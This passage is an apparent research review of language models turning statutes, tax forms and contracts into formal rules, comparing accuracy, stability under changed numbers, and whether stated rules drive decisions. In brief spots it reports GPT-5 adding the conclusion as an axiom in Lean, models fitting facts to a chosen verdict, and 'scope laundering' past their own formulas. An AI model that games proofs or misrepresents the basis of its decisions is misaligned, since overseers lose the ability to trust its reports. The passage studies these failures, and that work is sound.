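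Han and colleagues therefore also looked for proofs that cover every possible input. They sampled 50 cells (single boxes on a form) from the programs Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and compared each with a reference program. For 43 cells, Claude Code proved that the two always give the same result. For the other seven, it found inputs on which they differ. Six of the differences were errors by Opus 5.5. The seventh was an error in the reference, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions specify $200,000. Trying to prove that two programs are equivalent is therefore a good way to find disagreements, but someone still has to read the instructions to find out which program is right.

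Models can now write very long formal texts that a computer accepts. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formulated in Lean its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Old figures for how often a model's code fails to run are therefore out of date. But code that runs can still have the wrong meaning. In the claimcheck benchmark, all 182 defective specifications written for the programming language Dafny passed Dafny's verifier.

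Checking that a formalization means what it should is harder in law than in mathematics. To trust a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, people have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should, and Lean checks the proof. The tax program by Han and colleagues has more than 10,000 lines, and a large share of them are claims about what the forms require, which Lean cannot check.

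### Do lawyers write the same rules?

Comparing a model's rule with a human reference makes most sense if lawyers would broadly agree on the reference. Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to separately encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week they encoded four exceptions that allow fair use for purposes such as research or reporting the news. Before the second week they met for two hours to agree on the main terms, then encoded three other sections, again separately.

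The researchers measured how much of the code any two assistants had in common, both before and after cleaning it up, for example by making names and tenses uniform and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

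The similarity measure compares text, not legal effect, so a score of 0% does not mean the three disagreed about everything. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. To express a right to rent out recordings that does not cover computer programs, one assistant wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception. Both versions should give the same answers.

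Other differences could change a result. When someone copies a work for research or study, the Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether the copying is fair. Two assistants encoded these as obligations and the third as plain facts, so the third version cannot show that a decision-maker breached a duty to consider one of them. In the published rules, only one assistant included how much of the work was copied, though the others may have covered that elsewhere. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term, while an Australian court has considered research and study separately.

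The experiment involved three people and different sections each week, so it cannot show how much the meeting helped. Much of the variation plausibly comes from choosing terms. Amrollahi and colleagues removed most of that variation by giving their models a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates. If the models had to invent terms for each translation, their pass rates might well be lower.

Knowing how often the three encodings lead to different decisions would be more useful. Researchers could run all three on the same copyright disputes, or link their terms and have a solver search for facts that lead to different results, as Lawsky did with the two readings of section 121. Each difference would give lawyers a specific case to argue about, and the statute itself probably leaves some of those cases open.

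## Do intermediate rules make decisions more accurate and more stable?

A correct rule does not guarantee a better decision, because the model may misread the facts when it translates them into formal terms. It might have done better by answering directly. RLJP and L4L both predicted judgments more accurately with rules than without, but judges also use discretion, so it is hard to tell how much the rules helped. The effect is easier to measure in tax cases because each has one correct amount, which a program can compute.

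### From Alice's income to Alice's tax

Most of these tests use SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a dataset from 2020. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to stand alone and to remove ambiguities, and 376 invented cases (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*). In 276 cases the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes. People translated all the sections and cases into Prolog, so Prolog can compute the correct answer to each case.

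Suppose Alice earned $50,000 in 2015 and the question is how much tax she owes for that year. In the system of Kordjamshidi and colleagues, the language model would turn her income into four Prolog facts:

```
income_(alice_income_2015).
agent_(alice_income_2015, alice).
amount_(alice_income_2015, 50000).
start_(alice_income_2015, "2015-12-31").
```

The first line creates an event, and the others attach a person, an amount and a date to it. If Alice is married, the marriage is another event, with both spouses as agents. The query is owes_tax(alice, 2015, X). In the human-written rules, the tax under section 1 depends on taxable income under section 63, which depends on Alice's income, deductions and exemptions. Prolog works these out from the model's facts and returns the tax as X.

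The model has to follow the conventions of those rules exactly. In a "son" event the agent is the child, but in a "father" event the agent is the parent. If the model mixes them up, the program records Alice as her son's child, and she may lose an exemption even though every line is valid Prolog. The model also has to leave out the standard deduction because the rules already compute it.

### Wrong answers, missing answers and their cost

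Jurayj and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in August 2025, used the 100 questions about amounts. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

- Direct: the model reads the statutes and the case, then answers.
- Own rules: the model reads the same text and writes a Prolog program with both the rules and the facts. If the program fails to run properly or takes more than ten seconds, the system abstains.
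- Human rules: Prolog loads the human translation of the statutes, and the model translates only the case. It also sees the five most similar cases with their human translations.

The table shows how many of the 100 answers were correct, wrong and missing.

| Model | Direct | Own rules | Human rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
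| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

When the models wrote their own rules, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly. GPT-5 made 11 fewer mistakes but gave 23 fewer correct answers. Of the cases it answered, it got 80% right, compared with 76% when answering directly, so abstaining made its answers only slightly more reliable.

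A simpler way to abstain is to ask the model directly twice, without logic rules, and keep only the answers that agree. With this method, GPT-5 got 73 right and 9 wrong and left 18 unanswered, which is better on all three counts than when it wrote its own rules. The method worked badly for o3, which got 41 right and 17 wrong. The strictest filter kept GPT-4.1's direct answer only when it matched the result from the human rules. This produced no wrong answers but left 53 cases unanswered.

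The human rules helped every model in the table except DeepSeek-R1, which did far worse at translating cases than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that the training of "reasoning" models such as R1 favors step-by-step problem solving over accurate translation of text, but here Prolog handles the step-by-step solving.

They also estimated what the errors would cost a tax service that accepted liability for them. An abstention costs $270, the average amount an American spends to file a return. An answer that is too high costs the whole overpayment. An answer that is too low costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. Otherwise it costs nothing. If Alice owes $14,000, an answer of $15,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $4,000 costs $2,000, and an answer of $10,000 costs nothing.

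On this measure, o3's average cost per case fell from $6,432 when it answered directly to $47 when it used its own rules. GPT-5's fell from $299 to $123 with its own rules and to $16 with human-written ones. But a few large errors dominate these averages. With the human-written rules, GPT-4.1 was right slightly more often than GPT-5, yet its average cost was $248, compared with GPT-5's $16. Both models abstained five times, so the difference comes from their wrong answers. GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost about $230 in total, while GPT-4.1's eight cost about $23,000. A hundred cases are too few to set a price on such a service, and the estimate leaves out the cost of having people translate the statutes.

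### Yes-or-no questions and amounts

In May 2026 Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested twelve models, several of them newer, on both kinds of question. People had written the statute rules here too, so the study didn't test whether a model can turn a statute into rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, Prolog | Amounts, direct | Amounts, Prolog |
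|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 72.9 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 41.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 82.3 |

All twelve models did better on yes-or-no questions when they answered directly, and better on amounts when they used Prolog. The models that were worst at calculating amounts gained the most from Prolog. GPT-4o could work out hardly any of the amounts itself, but it could describe a case well enough for Prolog to calculate them. For GPT-5.1, the gain was one point, or about one case.

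About 100 of the yes-or-no questions require a calculation, and on these Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% when it answered directly and 98% when it used Prolog. The other 172 are about concepts, such as whether someone is a dependent, and on these it scored 92% directly and 80% with Prolog. Every other model also did worse with Prolog on the conceptual questions. These questions leave Prolog little to compute, but the model can still make mistakes when translating into Prolog.

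### What happens when the numbers change

SARA has been public for years, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4 at its launch, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a two-round multiple-choice quiz. In the first round, the model is given four versions of a SARA case, each with a few words replaced by synonyms, and a fifth option, "none of these", which is correct because none is the original text. This round shows which positions the model rarely picks. In the second round, the original text replaces the version in one of those positions. If the model now picks it, the text was probably in its training data.

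The contamination score corrects for lucky guesses:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₁ is how often the model picks the original, and p₀ is how often it picked the same letter in the first round. A model that picks the original 70% of the time, and picked that letter 10% of the time in the first round, scores 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 90% and 92%, GPT-5.2 between 67% and 73% on its medium setting, and GPT-4o between 24% and 29%. The quiz items include the answers, so a model that has memorized a case may have memorized its answer too. Models with high contamination scores also tended to do well on the yes-or-no questions when they answered directly. But many of these models are also newer and stronger, and the quiz can't show whether that or memorization explains their accuracy.

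The team therefore made new versions of the test, called SARA+. They changed numbers in the statutes, in both the English text and the Prolog rules, and changed amounts in the cases by up to 30%. A model that relies on memory should do worse on these versions. With both changes, GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions that require a calculation fell from 98% to 73%, but stayed at 95% with Prolog. The table averages the published scores of all twelve models.

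| Question | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Prolog, original | Prolog, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with calculation | 93.2 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| Amounts | 58.3 | 49.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 |

Some models lost accuracy even with Prolog. GPT-4o fell from 92% to 80% on the yes-or-no questions, matching its direct score, and o4-mini fell from 85% to 70% on amounts. Changing only the wording of the conceptual questions made little difference to either method. Direct answers were therefore much less stable when the numbers changed than when the wording did.

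Two features of SARA+ probably favor Prolog. The correct answers come from running the same rules that the Prolog system uses, so if a rule differs from its English text, the system is marked right and a model that read the English correctly is marked wrong. The new false claims also differ from the right amount by only 1% to 5%, so small arithmetic errors are more likely to produce wrong answers. Still, GPT-5's direct score fell to 85% when only the statutes changed. It may have used tax figures it remembered instead of the ones it was given, which would be a practical problem whenever a legislature changes a threshold.

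### When the model writes the rules as well

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) removes the human-written rules. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program, with or without sample programs to imitate. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on the hardest cases, with the number of cases in brackets.

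| Task | Measure | Direct | Prolog, no samples | Prolog, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (35) | Accuracy | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees (80) | Accuracy | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Tax, yes or no (30) | Macro-F1 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | Macro-F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law (78) | Macro-F1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

For GPT-5.1, Prolog again helped with amounts and hurt on most yes-or-no questions. Other models did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 41.2% of the tax amounts right directly and about 22% with Prolog. On baggage fees, o3 scored 37.8% directly, 18.5% with Prolog, and 90.8% with Prolog and sample programs. The airline's policy is the same in every case, so the samples probably gave o3 most of the rules it needed. Prolog scored higher in housing law, but a score below 50 is no better than guessing when yes and no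 are about equally common.

These scores understate what Prolog can do because the selection favored cases where Prolog goes wrong. To find hard cases, the team had three models write Prolog for every task and took as candidates the cases where at least one attempt failed. The small number of cases also makes the scores uncertain, by roughly 18 points either way for immigration.

Dou and colleagues examined hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time, and found that the kinds of mistake differed by field. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In calculating tax, the most common problem was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. For baggage, it was usually a faulty calculation. Prolog correctly computes the formula that the model writes, so a wrong formula still gives a wrong result.

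### Contracts and insurance

A company can justify checking its rules more carefully if it will use them thousands of times. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe such a system from their company, Delos AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the computational clauses of four commercial contracts into rules, and legal engineers reviewed the result. For each new event, such as a shipment, the smaller model GPT-5-mini chooses the relevant clause and supplies the facts, and a program applies the rules. The baselines were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which read the whole contract each time.

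On 400 synthetic events, the rule system was correct in 99.5% of cases, compared with 82.8% for the best baseline, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Almost all the difference came from contracts with many branches. On an energy contract with a single pricing procedure, two baselines matched the rule system at 100%. On a transport contract with 76 possible paths, the rule system scored 98% and the best baseline scored 46%. In 71% of their errors, the baselines used the wrong variable, such as the rate for a different weight class, and they rarely miscalculated.

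The comparison somewhat favors the rule system, because experts had reviewed its rules, while the baselines had no such help and had to search the whole contract. Sójka and Kowalczyk accept that the baselines would be stronger if they were shown only the relevant clauses. They also point out a drawback of stability. If the model misreads a clause during translation, the system repeats that error in every transaction until someone corrects it. Both errors the system made in the test came from GPT-5-mini, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out facts.

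Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, show how much depends on human help with the rules. They asked seven models nine questions about a simplified hospital insurance policy, ten times each. When answering directly, five of the models got the same seven questions right and the same two wrong every time. One of the two was about a self-inflicted injury, and the other was about an off-duty police officer bitten by his son. The policy excludes injuries from police service, but the bite was not one.

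When the models wrote the policy and the questions in Prolog without guidance, six of the seven did worse than before. GPT-4o fell from 78% to 60% and became erratic, with one correct answer in one trial and eight in another. The team then gave four models a list of the facts that every claim would contain. Three of them, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, wrote rules that answered all nine questions correctly in all five attempts. But this time the questions were already in Prolog, so part of the gain must come from the models not having to translate them.

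The team also tried two sections of a real student health plan, on fertility treatment. Experts supplied the vocabulary and helper rules, and the models wrote the coverage rules. The rules by o1 gave the right decision in 95% and 87% of the tests, and those by the other three models in 37% to 72%. GPT-4o, for instance, left out a requirement that women aged 39 or over have a recent hormone test. The experiment did not compare these results with decisions the models made directly, without writing rules. These experiments are about who pays for treatment, and comparable tests on diagnosis or the choice of treatment seem to be lacking.

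### Immigration and public services

A model's provider can also change the model without changing its name. In *Confidently Wrong*, a paper from the company Aethis, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight language models on rules with nested exceptions, where a requirement applies unless an exception does, and something else can override the exception. Their 225 scenarios cover two UK immigration requirements, construction insurance and an invented law on spacecraft. In the company's system, language models draft the rules and an SMT solver applies them.

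In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The team ran the seven failed scenarios ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April the model's error rate had dropped from about 10% to 1.5%, but its name had not changed, so an organization that had tested it in March would not have known that its behavior was different. A fixed set of rules, by contrast, gives the same result for the same inputs until someone edits it.

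The company's system matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but those answers come from its own formal rules, so the test measures consistency with those rules and can't show whether they state the law correctly. A better test uses 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks. The system was significantly more accurate on these cases than three leading models, by up to 41 points over Anthropic's. Simpson and colleagues chose the nine tasks partly because they involve rules with several conditions, so the advantage may not extend to other legal questions.

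Evidence from public services is thinner. The Danish project of Chalkidis and colleagues has a prototype chatbot that advises people after contact with someone who has Covid-19. A program applies rules taken from an 11-page government guideline. The language model only interprets the user's replies, for example by reading "No way, it is my neighbor" as "no" when asked whether they live together. The August 2026 paper gives no accuracy figures and does not compare the chatbot with one that answers directly. If the model misreads a reply, the program will still apply the rules to the wrong answer. The paper identifies this as the main remaining risk, so the chatbot displays its interpretation for the user to correct.

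### Do the newest models still need rules?

If models keep getting better at arithmetic, the advantage on amounts could disappear, as it nearly did for GPT-5.1 on SARA. But the advantage was still large in October 2026 on complete tax returns, which are longer. Han and colleagues compared programs that models wrote from tax forms with the same models' direct answers. The table shows the percentage of returns for 2025 that were entirely correct.

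| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | Program, first draft | Program, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 |

The direct scores are all multiples of 2% and the program scores are multiples of 2.5%, so the team probably used 50 returns for the direct scores and 40 for the programs. If those 40 are among the 50, the repaired programs would still beat the direct scores even if they had failed all ten missing returns. They would score 80% for GPT-6 and 74% to 76% for the other models.

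For Claude Opus 5.5, the first draft of the program did worse than direct answers with web search, and the gain came from repairs. The figures are for general self-debugging. The team's own method, which repairs one cell of a form at a time, did equally well with GPT-6 and worse with the other three. Correcting a program, unlike correcting a direct answer, also fixes every later return that uses the same line. But the model has to be good enough to write the program. The small model Qwen 3.6 8B got no returns right, even with repairs.

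Rules are thus most likely to help when an answer takes a long calculation or many branches, and when people have written the rules or tested them on known cases. The gain tends to disappear when the hard part is deciding whether a concept applies. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for Dutch insolvency law that combines hand-written rules with a language model that uses past judgments to settle the vague terms. An agency with such a system would have to measure accuracy on the vague terms separately, because an average over all questions could hide poor results on the ones people are most likely to dispute.

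## Does the model decide by the rule it states?

Even if a system that writes rules is more accurate than one that doesn't, the rule it displays may have had no effect on a particular decision. Suppose a model states the theft rule correctly and then outputs "not theft" for Mara's two-hour loan, which is the right answer under the rule. The model may have reached that answer only because she returned the bicycle, and stories in which people return things rarely end in a conviction. In that case, a lawyer who approved the rule would not have reviewed the actual basis for the decision.

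### What a solver guarantees

When a solver such as Prolog produces the verdict, this last step is faithful by construction, because the solver receives only the rules and facts, not the story.

The language model reads the story and may choose a verdict first, then write whatever facts that verdict needs. The displayed rule would still produce the output, but only because the model chose the facts to fit the verdict. GPT-5 did something similar in Kim and colleagues' Lean experiments, where it sometimes added the conclusion itself as an axiom.

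One way to detect this would be to have the model extract the facts twice, showing it a different rule each time. Whether Mara meant to keep the bicycle depends on the story, so the answer shouldn't change with the rule. If the model records the intention as true when a conviction requires it and as false when it doesn't, the model is fitting the facts to a verdict. A designer could also have the model extract the facts before it sees the rules or the charge. But the model would then have less idea of which facts matter, and giving it a list of predicates to fill in would reveal much of the rule.

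### Five models and their own formulas

Without a solver, nothing ensures that the verdict follows from the rule. In their June 2026 study of contracts, Wang and colleagues measured how much the two can differ. They used contract clauses and statements from the ContractNLI dataset, whose original labels reflect how people would ordinarily interpret the contract. Under strict entailment, 89 labels changed to "undetermined" (71 from "entailed" and 18 from "contradicted"), and another 20 changed in other ways.

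Unstated assumptions account for most of these changes. For example, one agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The team labeled the statement that confidential information may include things said aloud "undetermined", because the inference assumes that speech is a way or form of disclosure. Most lawyers would probably make that assumption without noticing it. For some of these pairs, the team also wrote a second statement that needs no such assumption. In this case, it was that confidential information may include recorded information.

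Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.627, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the pairs by chance. Most disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or undetermined. The best model in the study scored 83.0%, so it agreed with the final labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

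The paper is inconsistent about how many pairs the team relabeled. The text gives 400, but the label counts add up to 500. The figure of 500 looks more likely because the paper puts the most common label at 48% of the data, and the 295 undetermined pairs are 48% of the 610 pairs in the final dataset. This assumes that all 110 added pairs were entailed or contradicted, as the method implies.

The team compared four methods:

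- Short prompt: the model reads the annotation guidelines and answers directly.
- Long prompt: the model reads the instructions for writing formulas but still answers directly.
- Model as judge: the model writes the formulas and then gives the verdict itself, as if it had run the solver.
- Z3 as judge: the model writes the formulas and the solver gives the verdict.

The table shows accuracy in percent.

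| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Model as judge | Z3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Writing formulas helped Claude a great deal and helped Qwen and Llama a little. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the short prompt and no formulas. Answering "undetermined" every time would score 48%, which is more than Z3 scored with the formulas DeepSeek or Llama wrote.

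Z3 scores lower partly because some programs never ran properly and were apparently counted as wrong answers. Without those programs, Z3's accuracy on GPT-OSS's formulas would be about 64%, close to the model's own 65.3%. For Qwen, Z3 would still be about 12 points behind. These comparisons are rough because the paper doesn't give each model's own accuracy on just the cases whose programs ran properly.

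The figures for Claude are harder to reconcile. An accuracy of 74.5% through Z3 means that 25.5% of the verdicts were wrong, but the paper's breakdown of those errors adds up to only 12.0%, and it reports no invalid programs for Claude. Elsewhere the paper gives the same 25.5% as the rate of errors in Claude's code, so two counts may have been confused. If 12.0% is the right error rate, Z3's accuracy was 88%, higher than Claude's own accuracy on the formulas it wrote.

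### What a mismatch shows

In scope laundering, a model reports a definite verdict as if its formulas supported it, but the solver finds the statement undetermined. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate drops to 28.6% without the invalid inputs, for which the solver produced no verdict to compare with the model's.

In the reverse error, "implicit constraint blindness", the solver correctly derives a definite verdict but the model misses it. For example, a formula might mean that there is no third party to whom the recipient may disclose the information. This bans disclosure to every third party, but a model can overlook the ban because the formula doesn't contain the word "every". This error occurred in only 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, much less often than the models went beyond what their formulas implied.

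A model that goes beyond its formulas may still be right. If the formulas leave out that speech is a form of disclosure, Z3 will classify the point about spoken information as undetermined. A model that answers "entailed" departs from its own formulas, but many lawyers would agree with its answer. A model that omits the intention to deprive from the theft rule but still clears Mara of theft reaches the right verdict despite having written a bad rule. In the published scores, each of the five models was right more often than Z3 when the two disagreed, with invalid programs counted as errors for Z3.

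A mismatch shows that the formulas did not determine the verdict. The model may have ignored them or misapplied them, and the number of mismatches doesn't show which. The word "laundering" suggests an intent to disguise, which the experiment did not test. A match doesn't prove that the model used its formulas, since a model that ignored them but read the contract well would agree with Z3 on all the easy pairs.

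The prompt told the models to write their assumptions as formulas, and they sometimes wrote too many. For a clause requiring either party to return all materials on request, one model added axioms about permissions and about duties that survive the agreement, neither of which the clause mentions. A lawyer can at least see such an axiom and strike it out, which isn't possible if the model introduces the assumption only when it gives its verdict.

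### Comparing stated rules with behavior

Another approach is to ask a model for its rule and check whether the rule predicts what the model does. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) is an early example. It introduced the ArticulateRules dataset, in which models sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether a string contains the word "lizard", and then put the rule into words. On the rules that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7%. After being trained to apply ten of the rules almost perfectly, GPT-3 still stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can follow a rule reliably without being able to state it.

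Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it describes the model's behavior on a wide range of new inputs. They say that passing their test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a model that says it looks for "lizard" could pass the test while actually looking for either "lizard" or a nonsense word that never came up in the test.

A stated rule can also be wrong and still fit the model's behavior. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, July 2025), GPT-4 had to work out the meaning of a made-up adjective from labeled examples of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle. Before labeling each new set of objects, it stated the rule it had inferred. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time when "and", "or" and "not" were enough to express the true rule, and 95.5% of the time in a sample of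 rules that needed quantifiers. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of the 78 with quantifiers. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 ended up with "large and blue".

Loo and colleagues infer that the rules and the labels come from a common representation in the model. That is plausible, but their score only measures how often the rules and labels agree, and they can agree without one causing the other. Loo and colleagues also tested a statistical program that applies its rule by design, apart from some built-in random noise. Its labels agreed with its most probable rule only 90.2% of the time, a lower score than GPT-4's.

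*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) reports less encouraging results. Claude Opus 4.6 received 60 labeled points on a plane, predicted the labels of 400 more on a grid, and explained the rule it had used. In 14 of 20 such tasks, the explanation did not match the pattern in the data. This count compares the explanation with the data, not with the model's predictions. In four of the 14 tasks, the predictions were largely right, so the stated rule cannot describe how the model made them. In the other ten, the predictions were wrong too, and the stated rule may have described them accurately. The study therefore shows a clear mismatch between rule and behavior in four of 20 tasks, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

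Garnelo and Czarnecki also looked for simple programs that reproduce Claude's predictions. One that gives each point the label of its nearest example matched Claude's predictions on 91.0% of the grid. Claude may therefore have labeled points by their resemblance to the examples, even though its explanation described a general rule. A legal model could likewise decide Mara's case by its similarity to earlier bicycle cases while stating the theft rule.

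### Changing the rule and nothing else

A stronger test is to keep the facts fixed, change the rule, and see whether the decision changes accordingly. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, call this the "decisive control" for their work and say that they have not yet run it. Their model is given a written policy, such as releasing a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and picks an action from a list. They tested it on pairs of cases that differed in one fact, and after training it got both cases right in 98.7% of pairs. But a model that ignored the policy and had learned to refuse late requests could score just as well on this test.

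Take the theft rule with its four conditions and two stories about Mara. In one she borrows the bicycle for two hours, and in the other she sells it the same evening. The file records both takings as dishonest, and the bicycle is worth £200. Once the model has written the rule, a researcher edits it and lets the model continue to a verdict. If anything the rule does not establish counts as "not theft", the correct answers are:

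| Version of the rule | Loan | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not theft | Theft |
| Same conditions in another order | Not theft | Theft |
| Intention to deprive deleted | Theft | Theft |
| Intention to deprive negated | Theft | Not theft |
| Intention to deprive swapped for "worth more than £1,000" | Not theft | Not theft |

A model that decides from what it remembers of English law will give the answers in the top row every time. A model that changes its answer whenever the rule looks unfamiliar will also change it when only the order is different. The researcher should run each version several times, because outputs can vary, and should also run the stories without a rule. If the model clears the borrower without a rule, its correct answer under the original rule is very little evidence that it used the rule.

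The negated rule would have the model convict borrowers and acquit people who mean to keep what they take. A model might reasonably treat it as a typing error, so a failure to follow it would be hard to interpret. The swap is a fairer test because a real legislature could set a minimum value. Telling the model that the rules belong to an invented country would also help. If the verdicts change to match the edited rule, the rule influenced them, though other things may have too.

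Removing all the rules at once, as in RLJP's ablation, is a weaker test. Accuracy on law articles fell sharply without the rules, so the system clearly used their text. But a rule for theft also indicates what the article is about. A model that only matched words shared by the rule and the facts, ignoring "and" and "not", would also lose accuracy without the rules. An ablation also gives an average over thousands of cases, whereas a defendant needs to know whether a particular condition affected the decision in one case.

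Deleting one condition at a time can miss conditions that the model uses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues on multiple-choice medical questions. They removed the steps of the model's reasoning one by one and counted a step as causal only if the answer changed. If two steps each support the answer on their own, removing either one changes nothing, so the test counts neither as causal. For a rule that accepts either an intention to sell or an intention to keep, a researcher would also have to delete both conditions together.

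### The test outside law

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the editing test on twelve open models and four tasks unrelated to law. In one task, the model graded a chemistry answer by marking each item on a list as true or false and adding up the points. The researchers then flipped one of these marks and asked for the grade again. They chose tasks in which the intermediate structure fully determines the answer, so every edit has one correct result.

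Let m be the structure the model writes, y its decision, and C(m) the decision that the structure implies. The model is self-consistent if y = C(m). To be faithful in the strong sense, it must also satisfy y* = C(m*), where m* is the edited structure and y* is the new decision. The table shows the percentage of cases that met each standard, both as an average of the twelve models' published scores and for the largest model alone.

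| Task | Structure edited | Average, self-consistent | Average, strong | Qwen3-235B, self-consistent | Qwen3-235B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | List of graded items | 63 | 46 | 83 | 70 |
| Fact-checking | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 46 | 45 | 10 |
| Checking claims against tables | Database query | 29 | 22 | 66 | 56 |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46 | 23 | 74 | 16 |

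The largest model was least likely to follow the structure when it could solve the problem without it. It often disregarded an edited program trace because it could work out the output from the code. It usually followed the edit when grading the chemistry answer, which it could not do without adding up the points. If the same holds in law, a model is most likely to ignore a stated rule in familiar areas such as theft, where it already has a good idea of the answer.

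Edits that corrected a mistake generally had less effect than edits that introduced one. This is a bad sign for human review, because a lawyer who changes a model's rule is normally trying to correct it. Telling the model to prioritize the edited structure didn't reliably help. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training on examples that followed the edits raised the chemistry score to 73% but left fact-checking at 29%.

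Handing the final step to a program worked best. The model passed the structure to a tool, which computed the answer, and in most cases the gap between the two standards fell below three points. A solver gives the same guarantee and has the same limit, which is that the model must pass on the edited structure and not its own earlier version. Some small models failed to do so. In chemistry grading, a gap of 26 points remained for Gemma-2 2B.

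Somov and colleagues tested no closed commercial models and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Some of the failures were probably errors of arithmetic or logic rather than cases where a model ignored the structure. Today's strongest models may do considerably better.

### How close the legal tests come

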